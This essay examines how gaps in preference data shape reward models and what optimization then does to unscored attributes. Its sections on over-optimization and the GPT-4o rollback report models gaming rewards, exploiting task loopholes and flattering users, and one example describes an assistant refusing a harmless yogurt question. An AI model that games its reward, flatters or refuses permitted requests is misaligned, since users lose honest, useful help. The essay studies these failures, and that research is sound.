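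Researchers still disagree about how similar the answers of different models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, asked repeatedly for a metaphor involving time, gave answers that fell into just two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected new answers from 15 models and found one dominant metaphor, the river, with a long tail of rarer ones. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. The dominant metaphor would still be a problem for someone collecting comparisons. Among answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so four drawn at random would all use it about half the time.

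*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes other methods that intervene at different stages. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several plausible responses along with their probabilities, and DivPO keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data. These methods make better use of what a model can already write, but a difference that never appears among its responses cannot be selected.

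A developer can also use text that people wrote. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its option sets from Reddit comments, choosing ones that differ in meaning, sentiment and popularity. These comments may raise concerns that would not appear in any model's responses. But the procedure rejects any comment whose similarity score with one already chosen is 0.8 or higher. Two pieces of advice that match except that one says to ask the sister first might well be too similar to include together, even though comparing them would be ideal for measuring a preference about privacy.

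An auditor who reads only similar responses may not notice what they share. Jo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when measuring whether language models agree more than they should on multiple-choice questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement seemed to vanish, because the method attributed shared successes and failures to the questions' difficulty. It reappeared as they added other developers' models. Similarly, if every response tells the man to inform the office, an auditor could assume that any sensible answer includes that advice until someone supplies a response without it.

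## How reward models score attributes the data leave open

If every response in a preference dataset tells the man to inform the whole office about his sister's epilepsy, the judges' choices contain no information about discretion. A reward model trained on those choices will usually still score discreet and indiscreet answers differently. The difference depends on the base model (the language model from which the reward model starts), the random seed, and how the reward model generalizes from attributes that do differ between responses.

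### Where the score comes from

In the simplest kind of reward model, which has one weight per attribute, training adjusts the weights a little after each pair:

change in w = η(1 − p)d

Here d lists the differences between the chosen and the rejected response, p is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, and η is a small step size. If the privacy entry of d is zero in every pair, training never changes the privacy weight. A weight that starts at 0.8 or −0.8 has the same value after a million pairs. Developers often set new weights at random, so the random seed could determine whether this model scores discretion above or below indiscretion.

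A developer could keep privacy from affecting the model's scores by starting every weight at zero, or by adding a penalty that shrinks weights the data do not support. But this would be the developer's choice rather than the judges', and it would still be wrong if patients care about privacy.

Large neural networks have no separate weight for privacy, so training on other attributes can change how they score it. Suppose a base model represents each response by a single number, its accuracy score plus half its privacy score, and the reward model multiplies this number by a weight. The training pairs differ only in accuracy, and the best-fitting weight is 2. Each extra point of privacy then raises the reward by 1, although no judge compared responses that differed in privacy. If two responses are equally accurate but one scores a point higher on privacy, the model predicts that judges will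 pick that one 73 times in 100.

If another base model represents responses by accuracy minus half the privacy score, the same data produce the same weight of 2, but the prediction falls to 27 in 100. The two reward models fit the training data equally well. The judges' true weight on privacy in the running example is 3, so the correct prediction is 95 in 100.

### Freedom and love

The best evidence that base models matter in practice comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten highly ranked public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored nouns as answers to 54 variations of two questions, which asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever in one word. The nouns came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad concerns, agency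 and communion. Agency covers individual goals and includes words such as "freedom" and "success", while communion covers relationships and includes "love" and "friends".

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the "best thing" questions than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency. Those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency, so the Llama-based models still scored communion words highly.

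The pattern reversed for the "worst thing" questions, whereas a model that simply gave high scores to certain words would rank them highly for both questions. The results were less clear when Christian and colleagues used a dictionary of five moral concerns. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst. These differences may have more to do with which words score well than with what the models treat as good.

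The public models also differ in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models themselves. In a small Gemma and a small Llama, the probabilities of the words as answers already showed the same split, both before and after the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The researchers then compared larger and smaller chat models from the two families. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned more toward "freedom" and Gemma more toward "love".

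### The same data on different base models

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stabilized about a third of the way through without ever closing.

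They also trained on subsets of another dataset, Unified Feedback, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others persisted even with that many pairs. Another group's models showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group's training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

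An audit of the dataset alone would have the same result whichever of these base models is used, so a developer could not learn from it whether the resulting reward model will favor freedom or love.

Christian and colleagues did not measure whether the two responses in each training pair differed in agency or communion, but among tens of thousands of ordinary pairs, some surely did. The gap also narrowed because both models moved toward each other, which suggests that the data contained some relevant information. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" more highly, and the Llama-based one did the same with communion words such as "families". The experiment therefore shows that inherited scores can survive a weak signal, but not what happens when an attribute is strictly constant.

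For the same reason, the figure of 100,000 pairs is no reassurance about a constant attribute. Such an attribute's score can change only through generalization from other attributes, which might widen a gap between base models as easily as close it. The study also fixed the random seed, so it doesn't show how much the gap depends on the seed.

An experiment could distinguish datasets that carry a weak signal about an attribute from those that carry none. Researchers would rate a large pool of responses for agency and communion, then build several datasets from the same prompts. In one dataset, the two responses in each pair would match in agency and in communion. In the others, 5% or 50% of the pairs would differ. A judge with a known preference would label every pair. The researchers would train reward models on Llama, Gemma and Qwen with several seeds each, and test them on new pairs that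 differ only in agency or communion. If the argument about constant attributes is right, adding data should reliably close the gap between base models only in the datasets where some pairs differ.

### Learning about politeness and forgetting about harm

A control experiment in Puri and Prakash (2026), *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, nearly holds an attribute constant. They further trained a public Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in every pair gave sound advice, and the label always favored the politer one. In a pair about afternoon headaches, for instance, both answers suggest drinking water, taking breaks and seeing a doctor if the headaches persist. The politer answer adds sympathy, while the other mentions caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes.

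Puri and Prakash then tested the model on 799 new pairs of answers, each with one answer giving harmful advice and one giving sound advice. The original reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After the politeness training, it did so in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of the medical ones. The average gap in reward between sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 to 3.

Training that never compared sound advice with harmful advice had therefore changed how the model scored harm. A likely reason is that the politer answers in training were also less specific, and the harmful answers in the test were more reassuring than the sound ones. The model may have learned to reward reassurance in general. An auditor who checked the 1,000 training pairs for harmful advice would have found none and might have concluded that the pairs couldn't affect the score for harm.

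This evidence comes mostly from a single run, and the starting model had already learned from an earlier dataset of 26 million preference pairs to penalize harmful advice. It therefore shows how a learned penalty can weaken, but not how a reward model scores something that no preference data covered.

The base model and the training data can both affect the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested three reward models that share a training pipeline but have different base models. They took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model favored the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, the Llama version 31%, and a version based on a much smaller Qwen model 43%. A reward model that the research institute AllenAI trained on the same Llama base did so 58%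 of the time. The base model also affects how reward models judge style, though less strongly. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models rank their own base model's writing slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they learned from.

### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data. They trained models for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one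 behavior. D'Amour and colleagues link this to a lack of positivity, the causal inference condition that a constant attribute violates.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per size and task. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

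But when two of these reward models came from different pretraining runs, they disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new responses was best. Near-ties probably account for some of this, but they cannot explain why reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. The pretraining seed determines a model's starting parameters and which texts it is trained on, so even two reward models with the same design can differ in how they score an attribute that the preference data leave open.

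### What disagreement reveals, and what a shared base hides

An auditor can use this by training an ensemble, a set of reward models that learn from the same data, and looking for responses on which they disagree. For example, five copies of the simple reward model might start with privacy weights of 1.5, −0.5, 0.4, −1.2 and 2.1. All five learn the same weights on accuracy and length, so they rank every pair in the dataset the same way. But on a new pair in which response A is half a unit more accurate and response B is one unit more discreet, three score A higher and two score B higher.

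The members' disagreement could help an auditor notice privacy even if nobody had listed it as an attribute. However, someone has to supply a pair that differs in privacy, since the members agree on all the original pairs. Someone also has to read the pairs they disagree on and work out what those pairs have in common.

If all five members share the base model that represents a response by accuracy plus half its privacy score, they all give the same reward for discretion, so their disagreement is zero even though no judge expressed a view on it. If they shared the base model that subtracts half the privacy score instead, they would all reward indiscretion, again with zero disagreement.

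Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this. They treat each member's score as the true quality of the response plus an error, part of which all the members share. Adding any function to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as ratings by patients, or further assumptions.

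Their formulas also show that members can agree more closely even when their mean score is less accurate. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and the individual errors a variance of 0.1, five members have an average disagreement of 0.08, and the error of their mean score has a variance of 1.02. If there is no shared error and the individual errors have a variance of 1, disagreement rises to 0.8, but the variance of the mean's error falls to 0.2.

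Experiments also suggest that sharing a pretrained model limits what an ensemble of reward models can reveal. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model and found a correlation of at most 0.36 between the members' disagreement and their error. They suspected that the shared base made the members too similar, and suggested training several language models instead.

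Eisenstein and colleagues found that using an ensemble of reward models helped. They used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged the picks against ordinary summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

Even the five separately pretrained members of the ensemble shared some errors in how they generalized. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists, so on average the judges showed no preference for them. After training against the ensemble, however, an assistant used lists in about half of its answers.

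Reward models that share a base can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring components that were trained on the same preferences and attached to one frozen Gemma model, yet gave substantially different rewards to the same benchmark responses. Disagreement within such an ensemble can reveal an attribute that the components are free to weigh differently, but not one that the frozen model fails to represent or ties to something else.

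*RewardUQ* (2026) compared methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. It recommends starting from models already tuned for reward modeling. This is sensible for predicting choices on a benchmark, but it could make an ensemble worse at finding gaps in the preference data, because every member would start with the same learned preferences.

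Disagreements between reward models from different sources may be more useful. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), an assistant trained to be harmless refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored such refusals positively, while a second harmlessness model scored them negatively. The two models may have been trained on different data, so their disagreement does not prove a gap in either dataset, but it would have given an auditor a reason to check refusals of harmless questions.

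### Whether pretraining fills the gaps well

The scores a reward model inherits from its base model may be reasonable. The base model has learned from a great deal of text in which people give advice, complain, apologize and argue about right and wrong, including about privacy. The reward model may therefore score discretion sensibly even if no judge ever compared a discreet answer with an indiscreet one. If so, many gaps in a preference dataset would do little damage.

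Some of the evidence supports this. Puri and Prakash also tested the chat models underlying their reward models. The Llama model gave the sound answer a higher probability than the harmful one in about 75% of the pairs, and the Qwen model in about 78%, after adjusting for length. The disagreement Christian and colleagues found is also fairly mild, since most people would consider both "freedom" and "love" good.

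Another result of Puri and Prakash supports the optimistic case. After they trained the Llama-based reward model to prefer harmful financial advice, it also preferred harmful medical advice in 97% of test pairs. The network apparently represents bad advice similarly across fields. If so, learning to prefer sound advice in one field should also carry over to others, and a dataset would not have to cover every field.

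The percentages for the chat models are weaker evidence than they look, because these models had already been instruction-tuned and pretraining alone may not explain the results. Even so, they favored the harmful answer in about a quarter of the pairs. Harmful medical advice is also an easy case, because almost everyone agrees that it is bad. Where people disagree, a base model can only score what the data leave open by some particular balance of values. The 21 language models in the study of value-laden answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, which many of the people surveyed did not share.

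A reward model can also fail to score an attribute correctly even when its base model represents that attribute well. The optimistic argument assumes that good qualities are linked inside the network, so that learning to reward some of them raises the score for the rest. The politeness experiment suggests that an innocent quality can also be linked to a harmful one. In the epilepsy example, advice to tell the whole office could seem more thorough, since more colleagues would know what to do during a seizure. A reward model that had learned from other medical pairs to favor thoroughness might then score that answer above advice to ask the sister first, even if its base model represents privacy well.

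## What optimization does to an attribute the reward model misses

A reward model that scores discretion badly does no harm until a developer trains an assistant on its scores, which increases whatever the model rewards. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it strongly. A common worry about incomplete preference data is that training will degrade any attribute the data left out. This depends largely on whether the reward model ignores the attribute or gives it the wrong weight.

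### A proof that ignored attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the state of the world as a list of L attributes. People's utility rises with every attribute, but an agent maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, its floor.

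Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. To prove this, suppose the agent settles on a state where a missing attribute, such as privacy, is above its minimum. Lowering privacy slightly frees some resources, which the agent can spend on an attribute in the proxy. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, so the agent had not finished optimizing.

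Their main illustration is a system that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7. The table shows one path the system could take.

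| Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest total the resources allow, and then falls to 14.1. The agent leaves people slightly worse off than they were at the start, but only after the proxy has covered 99% of the distance to its maximum.

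The second theorem concerns much larger losses. For any level of utility, however low, full optimization will bring utility down to that level or below if the floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every utility level, the possible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

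Showing such a loss requires a different constraint from the one in the content example, where pushing diversity below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them, because the square of a negative number is positive. Suppose utility is accuracy plus privacy, both start at 0, and e^accuracy + e^privacy can be at most 2. Accuracy then stays below 0.7, however much privacy the agent gives up. If privacy can fall no lower than −10, an agent that maximizes accuracy alone ends with a utility of about −9.3. If privacy can fall to −100, the agent ends with about −99.3. The loss is this large because the agent keeps giving up privacy for ever smaller gains in accuracy, whereas utility would not fall if the two attributes always traded one for one.

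### How far reward models meet the conditions

The proof requires a proxy whose score does not depend on the missing attribute at all, whereas a reward model's score usually depends somewhat on attributes the data leave open. Even a weight that is too small helps if it has the right sign. In the content example, a proxy that gives diversity and well-being half the weight of revenue and engagement leads to a final utility of 19.0 instead of 14.1. A tenth of the weight leads to 15.5.

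The proof also requires the attributes to compete. In a chat assistant they do to some extent, because response length and readers' patience are limited. But telling the man to ask his sister which colleagues should know about her epilepsy takes one sentence and doesn't make the first-aid advice less accurate. If dropping that sentence makes no room for anything that would raise the reward, training creates no pressure to drop it.

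Finally, the agent in the theorem optimizes without limit, whereas developers eventually stop training and usually penalize drift from the original model. In the content example, stopping halfway could leave people better off than either no optimization or full optimization.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a more general theorem, due to Joar Skalse and others, that doesn't require competition for resources. Two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank some pair of behaviors in opposite orders. When an agent can vary its behavior continuously, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all behaviors identically or one of them scores all behaviors the same. A reward model that ignores privacy is therefore hackable relative to a reward function that values it, because the model gives a higher score for a tiny gain in accuracy however much privacy is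 lost. But the theorem shows only that some harmful change would raise the reward model's score, not that training would find that change instead of one that improves accuracy and leaves privacy alone.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that sufficiently capable agents would cause catastrophes by pursuing almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one learned from preference data. To prevent this, the objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. A preference dataset cannot supply more of this information than its own size in bits. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

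The argument assumes an environment where competently pursuing an arbitrary goal turns out far worse than acting at random. This is plausible for one of the paper's examples, an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, but much less plausible for an assistant that writes one answer about seizures, which a person reads and may ignore.

### What a penalty for drift does to an ignored attribute

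With a penalty for drift, one can work out exactly what the best possible training would do to an ignored attribute. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes response y, and π(y) the probability after training. The developer maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r is the reward, and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Consider the distribution

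π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The sum is now the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so π* is the best the developer can do. Liu and colleagues give the same formula for π*, which is also the starting point for Direct Preference Optimization.

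Suppose the reward depends only on accuracy, not on privacy. Two equally accurate responses get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Training therefore doesn't change the share of responses that protect privacy among those of any given accuracy.

Suppose half of the original model's answers are thorough and half are brief. If 40% of the thorough answers and 70% of the brief ones are discreet, then 55% are discreet overall. If the reward for a thorough answer is 2 points higher and β is 1, training raises the share of thorough answers to 88%, and the share of discreet answers falls to 44%. With a weaker penalty, the share of discreet answers would fall further, but never below 40%, the share among thorough answers.

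The same calculation works for attributes measured on a scale. Suppose accuracy and privacy in the original model's responses both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.3. If the reward is 2 times accuracy and β is 0.5, training raises average accuracy by 2/0.5, or 4 standard deviations. Average privacy falls by 0.3 times as much, or 1.2 standard deviations, so the average response now protects privacy less than about 88% of the original ones did. With no correlation, average privacy would stay the same, and with a positive correlation it would improve.

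People may still be better off overall. In the running example, the judges' true weights are 2 on accuracy and 3 on privacy, so the gain of 4 in accuracy adds 8 in value and the loss of 1.2 in privacy removes 3.6. Training would do net harm only if privacy mattered more than 3.3 times as much as accuracy. It would then do harm from the first step, because the gain and the loss grow in proportion in this example.

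These results are consistent with the theorem about floors. If the most accurate possible responses were all completely indiscreet, privacy among the original model's responses of that kind would already be at the floor, and very strong optimization would end up there. The formula shows that an ignored attribute declines only to the extent that the original model's high-scoring responses already lack it.

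Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They propose that a reward model compresses many human concerns into one score, so very different responses can score the same. In their account, optimization pushes assistants into these blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. One of their examples is a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

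According to the formula, training would not change the ratio of fabricated to valid proofs among those that look equally convincing, but fabrications may already outnumber valid proofs. If the original model writes nine convincing fabrications for every convincing valid proof, and training raises convincing proofs from 10% to 90% of its answers, then convincing fabrications rise from 9% to 81% of its answers. So Wang and colleagues' worry is justified wherever the original model earns high scores in the bad way much more often than in the good way. An auditor could check this for discretion before training by sampling high-scoring responses from the original model and counting how many are discreet, but only if the auditor had already thought of discretion.

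### A wrong weight does more damage than no weight

If a reward model learns to penalize discretion, perhaps because its base model links indiscretion with thoroughness, training will directly reduce discretion. The table shows how much difference this makes in the bell-curve example, assuming that accuracy and privacy are uncorrelated and that β is 0.5. The reward model has the correct weight of 2 on accuracy, so accuracy always rises by 4. The last column gives the change in what people value, using their true weights of 2 on accuracy and 3 on privacy.

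| Reward model's weight on privacy | Change in privacy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | +6 | +26 |
| 0 | 0 | +8 |
| −1 | −2 | +2 |
| −3 | −6 | −10 |

Ignoring privacy gives up most of the possible benefit but does no damage. A moderately wrong weight on privacy cancels most of the gain from accuracy, and a badly wrong one leaves people worse off than before training. Halving β would double every change in the table. If the paired responses never differed on privacy, the developer could not learn which row applies by auditing the dataset.

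A reward model can also give the wrong weight to attributes less subtle than privacy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

A wrong weight can also go unnoticed because the responses it favors are rare at first. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the original model writes two ordinary responses 49% of the time each and a third response 2% of the time. The true acceptability of the three responses is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus a spurious component that favors the third response. Suppose this component adds 0.4 to the third response's reward and nothing to the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

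Before training, average acceptability is 0.74. With β at 0.1, training mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first, and average acceptability rises to 0.82. With β at 0.02, the third response makes up 86% of the output, and average acceptability falls to 0.47. The average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.53 to 0.63, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady progress.

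An auditor would have had little chance of catching this in the data. If the developer drew pairs at random from the original model, only about 4% of them would contain the third response and one of the others, which is below the 5% minimum that Movva and colleagues used.

### Over-optimization in experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. Asking people to judge every step of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained a smaller reward model on data labeled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against the smaller one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that the smaller model's score kept rising as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the gold score first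 rose and then fell.

Newer experiments with the same design have produced both large gains and losses. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts and to follow general instructions. On summaries, ordinary training raised all four models' win rates against human-written references, by between 5 points (from 15.7% to 21.0%) and 54 points (from 35.6% to 89.9%). On instructions, the same method lowered both models' win rates, from 37.8% to 26.9% and from 47.9% to 42.3%.

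The summarizer that gained only 5 points reached its highest gold score partway through training. Its gold score then collapsed while its score from the smaller reward model kept rising. The smaller model's accuracy on the summarizer's new responses also fell toward 50%, which is no better than guessing. When the penalty for drift was very weak, the gold score collapsed even with the remedy Ono and colleagues propose.

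Their remedy gives a response less influence if a slight change in the reward model would move its score from above the average for its prompt to below it, or the reverse. With a stronger penalty, it raised the same summarizer's win rate to 60.0%. The method suits scores that the data barely support. But if a reward model has firmly learned the wrong weight, small changes will not reverse its judgments, and the method will treat them as reliable.

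Researchers disagree about whether decline is inevitable. Wang and colleagues call it a structural guarantee when developers optimize a compressed objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) replies that an imperfect reward does not force any particular curve. Its example is a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response, which is harmless to optimize because it still ranks responses correctly. The outcome depends on how the error relates to the behavior that training favors. The results on summaries and instructions support this view, as does the difference between ignoring privacy and penalizing it.

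The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues report that Direct Preference Optimization and related methods show similar declines, sometimes before training has completed one pass through the data.

In at least one recent case, optimization did harm almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to reason about legal questions. Its reward climbed during training, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got wrong 141 questions it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, which might well have made them more convincing to a reader without legal training.

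None of these studies isolates an attribute that the training pairs held constant. Ono and colleagues' reward model could have failed because it had too little data about attributes that did vary, or because new attributes began to matter as the responses changed. A gold reward model also cannot detect a loss in an attribute it doesn't score. If its score didn't depend on privacy, a summarizer could start disclosing private details without changing the measured result.

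A related problem arises without preference data. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited loopholes in task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. Most developers could not fix this just by improving a preference dataset.

### Asking people again as the assistant changes

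The most promising reply to the worry about missing attributes is that developers can collect preferences more than once. If training makes the assistant less discreet, people can compare its new responses, and their choices may reveal a preference for discretion that the first dataset could not.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in their own model. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, relative to the resources this uses. At the start of the content example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have 1/14, because an extra unit takes more resources when an attribute is already plentiful. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is therefore good for the moment. If a person regularly updates the proxy in this way, utility is guaranteed to improve until all four attributes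 reach 5, where each has a sensitivity of 1/10. The person should then switch the agent off.

The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A wasteful agent might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person must also be able to tell which attributes are currently the most sensitive, including those the proxy leaves out. A developer who has never thought of privacy can't add it to the proxy when privacy runs short.

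Preference data relax this last condition, because judges can prefer discreet responses even if nobody has named discretion, as long as some pairs differ on it. If a share p of the assistant's responses are discreet, two independent responses differ on discretion with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose only 1% are discreet at first, so about 2% of pairs differ. If training happens to raise the share to 30%, 42% of new pairs will differ, and a second round of comparisons will provide a great deal of information about privacy.

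But training can also reduce variation. If half of the responses were discreet at first and only 1% are after training, the proportion of pairs that differ in discretion falls from 50% to 2%. The assistant has become much less discreet, but judges now almost always choose between two indiscreet responses, so the change is visible only across rounds. Developers could address this by keeping the earlier comparisons or pairing new responses with old ones.

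*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated feedback over four rounds. In each round, the latest version of a small language model wrote pairs of responses, a gold reward model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized against it. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had drifted far enough. By the fourth, it stayed positive even when the drift was large. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Improvements leveled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained however the researchers combined the data.

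Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's model, a badly over-optimized model did not recover, even with better data.

The judge in this experiment was a program that scored every response by the same standard and always detected anything it could measure. Human judges might miss a gradual change or come to like it. The experiment therefore shows that fresh comparisons can correct a reward model when the judge reliably detects what has gone wrong, but it doesn't test whether people would detect it.

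### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An unwanted change can pass a developer's tests and then be discovered once people use the model. For example, in late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

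The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

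If that explanation is right, agreeableness was weighted wrongly, not ignored. Users' ratings rewarded more of it than was good for the users, and the primary signal had offset this until its relative influence fell.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mainly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also let a small group of users try the new model and compared it with the old one using their ratings, their preferences between responses and how much they used it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model.

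The comparison with users was a weak check on sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, both the training and the test will favor a model that flatters.

Experts at OpenAI also spent time talking with the model. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during these hands-on tests. None of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked it either. OpenAI chose to trust the good measurements over the experts' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

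The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations, block releases over problems with behavior and personality, give more weight to experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

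Sycophancy was already a known problem. Sharma and colleagues had published their study of it in 2023, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for GPT-4o, and the company's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. But the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release did not cover it. The case is good evidence that a developer's checks can omit a well-known attribute, but it is not evidence of an attribute that nobody could have thought of.

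The ChatGPT flattery episode also shows that repeated feedback can work, since OpenAI reversed the change within days. But flattery is unusually easy to notice because users see it in their own conversations, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If an update had made the assistant more willing to advise disclosing a relative's illness, the relative would never have seen the conversation, and the user might have been satisfied with the advice.

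### Goblins

Another case from OpenAI involves an attribute that hardly anyone would have thought to list. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation had flagged the habit. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

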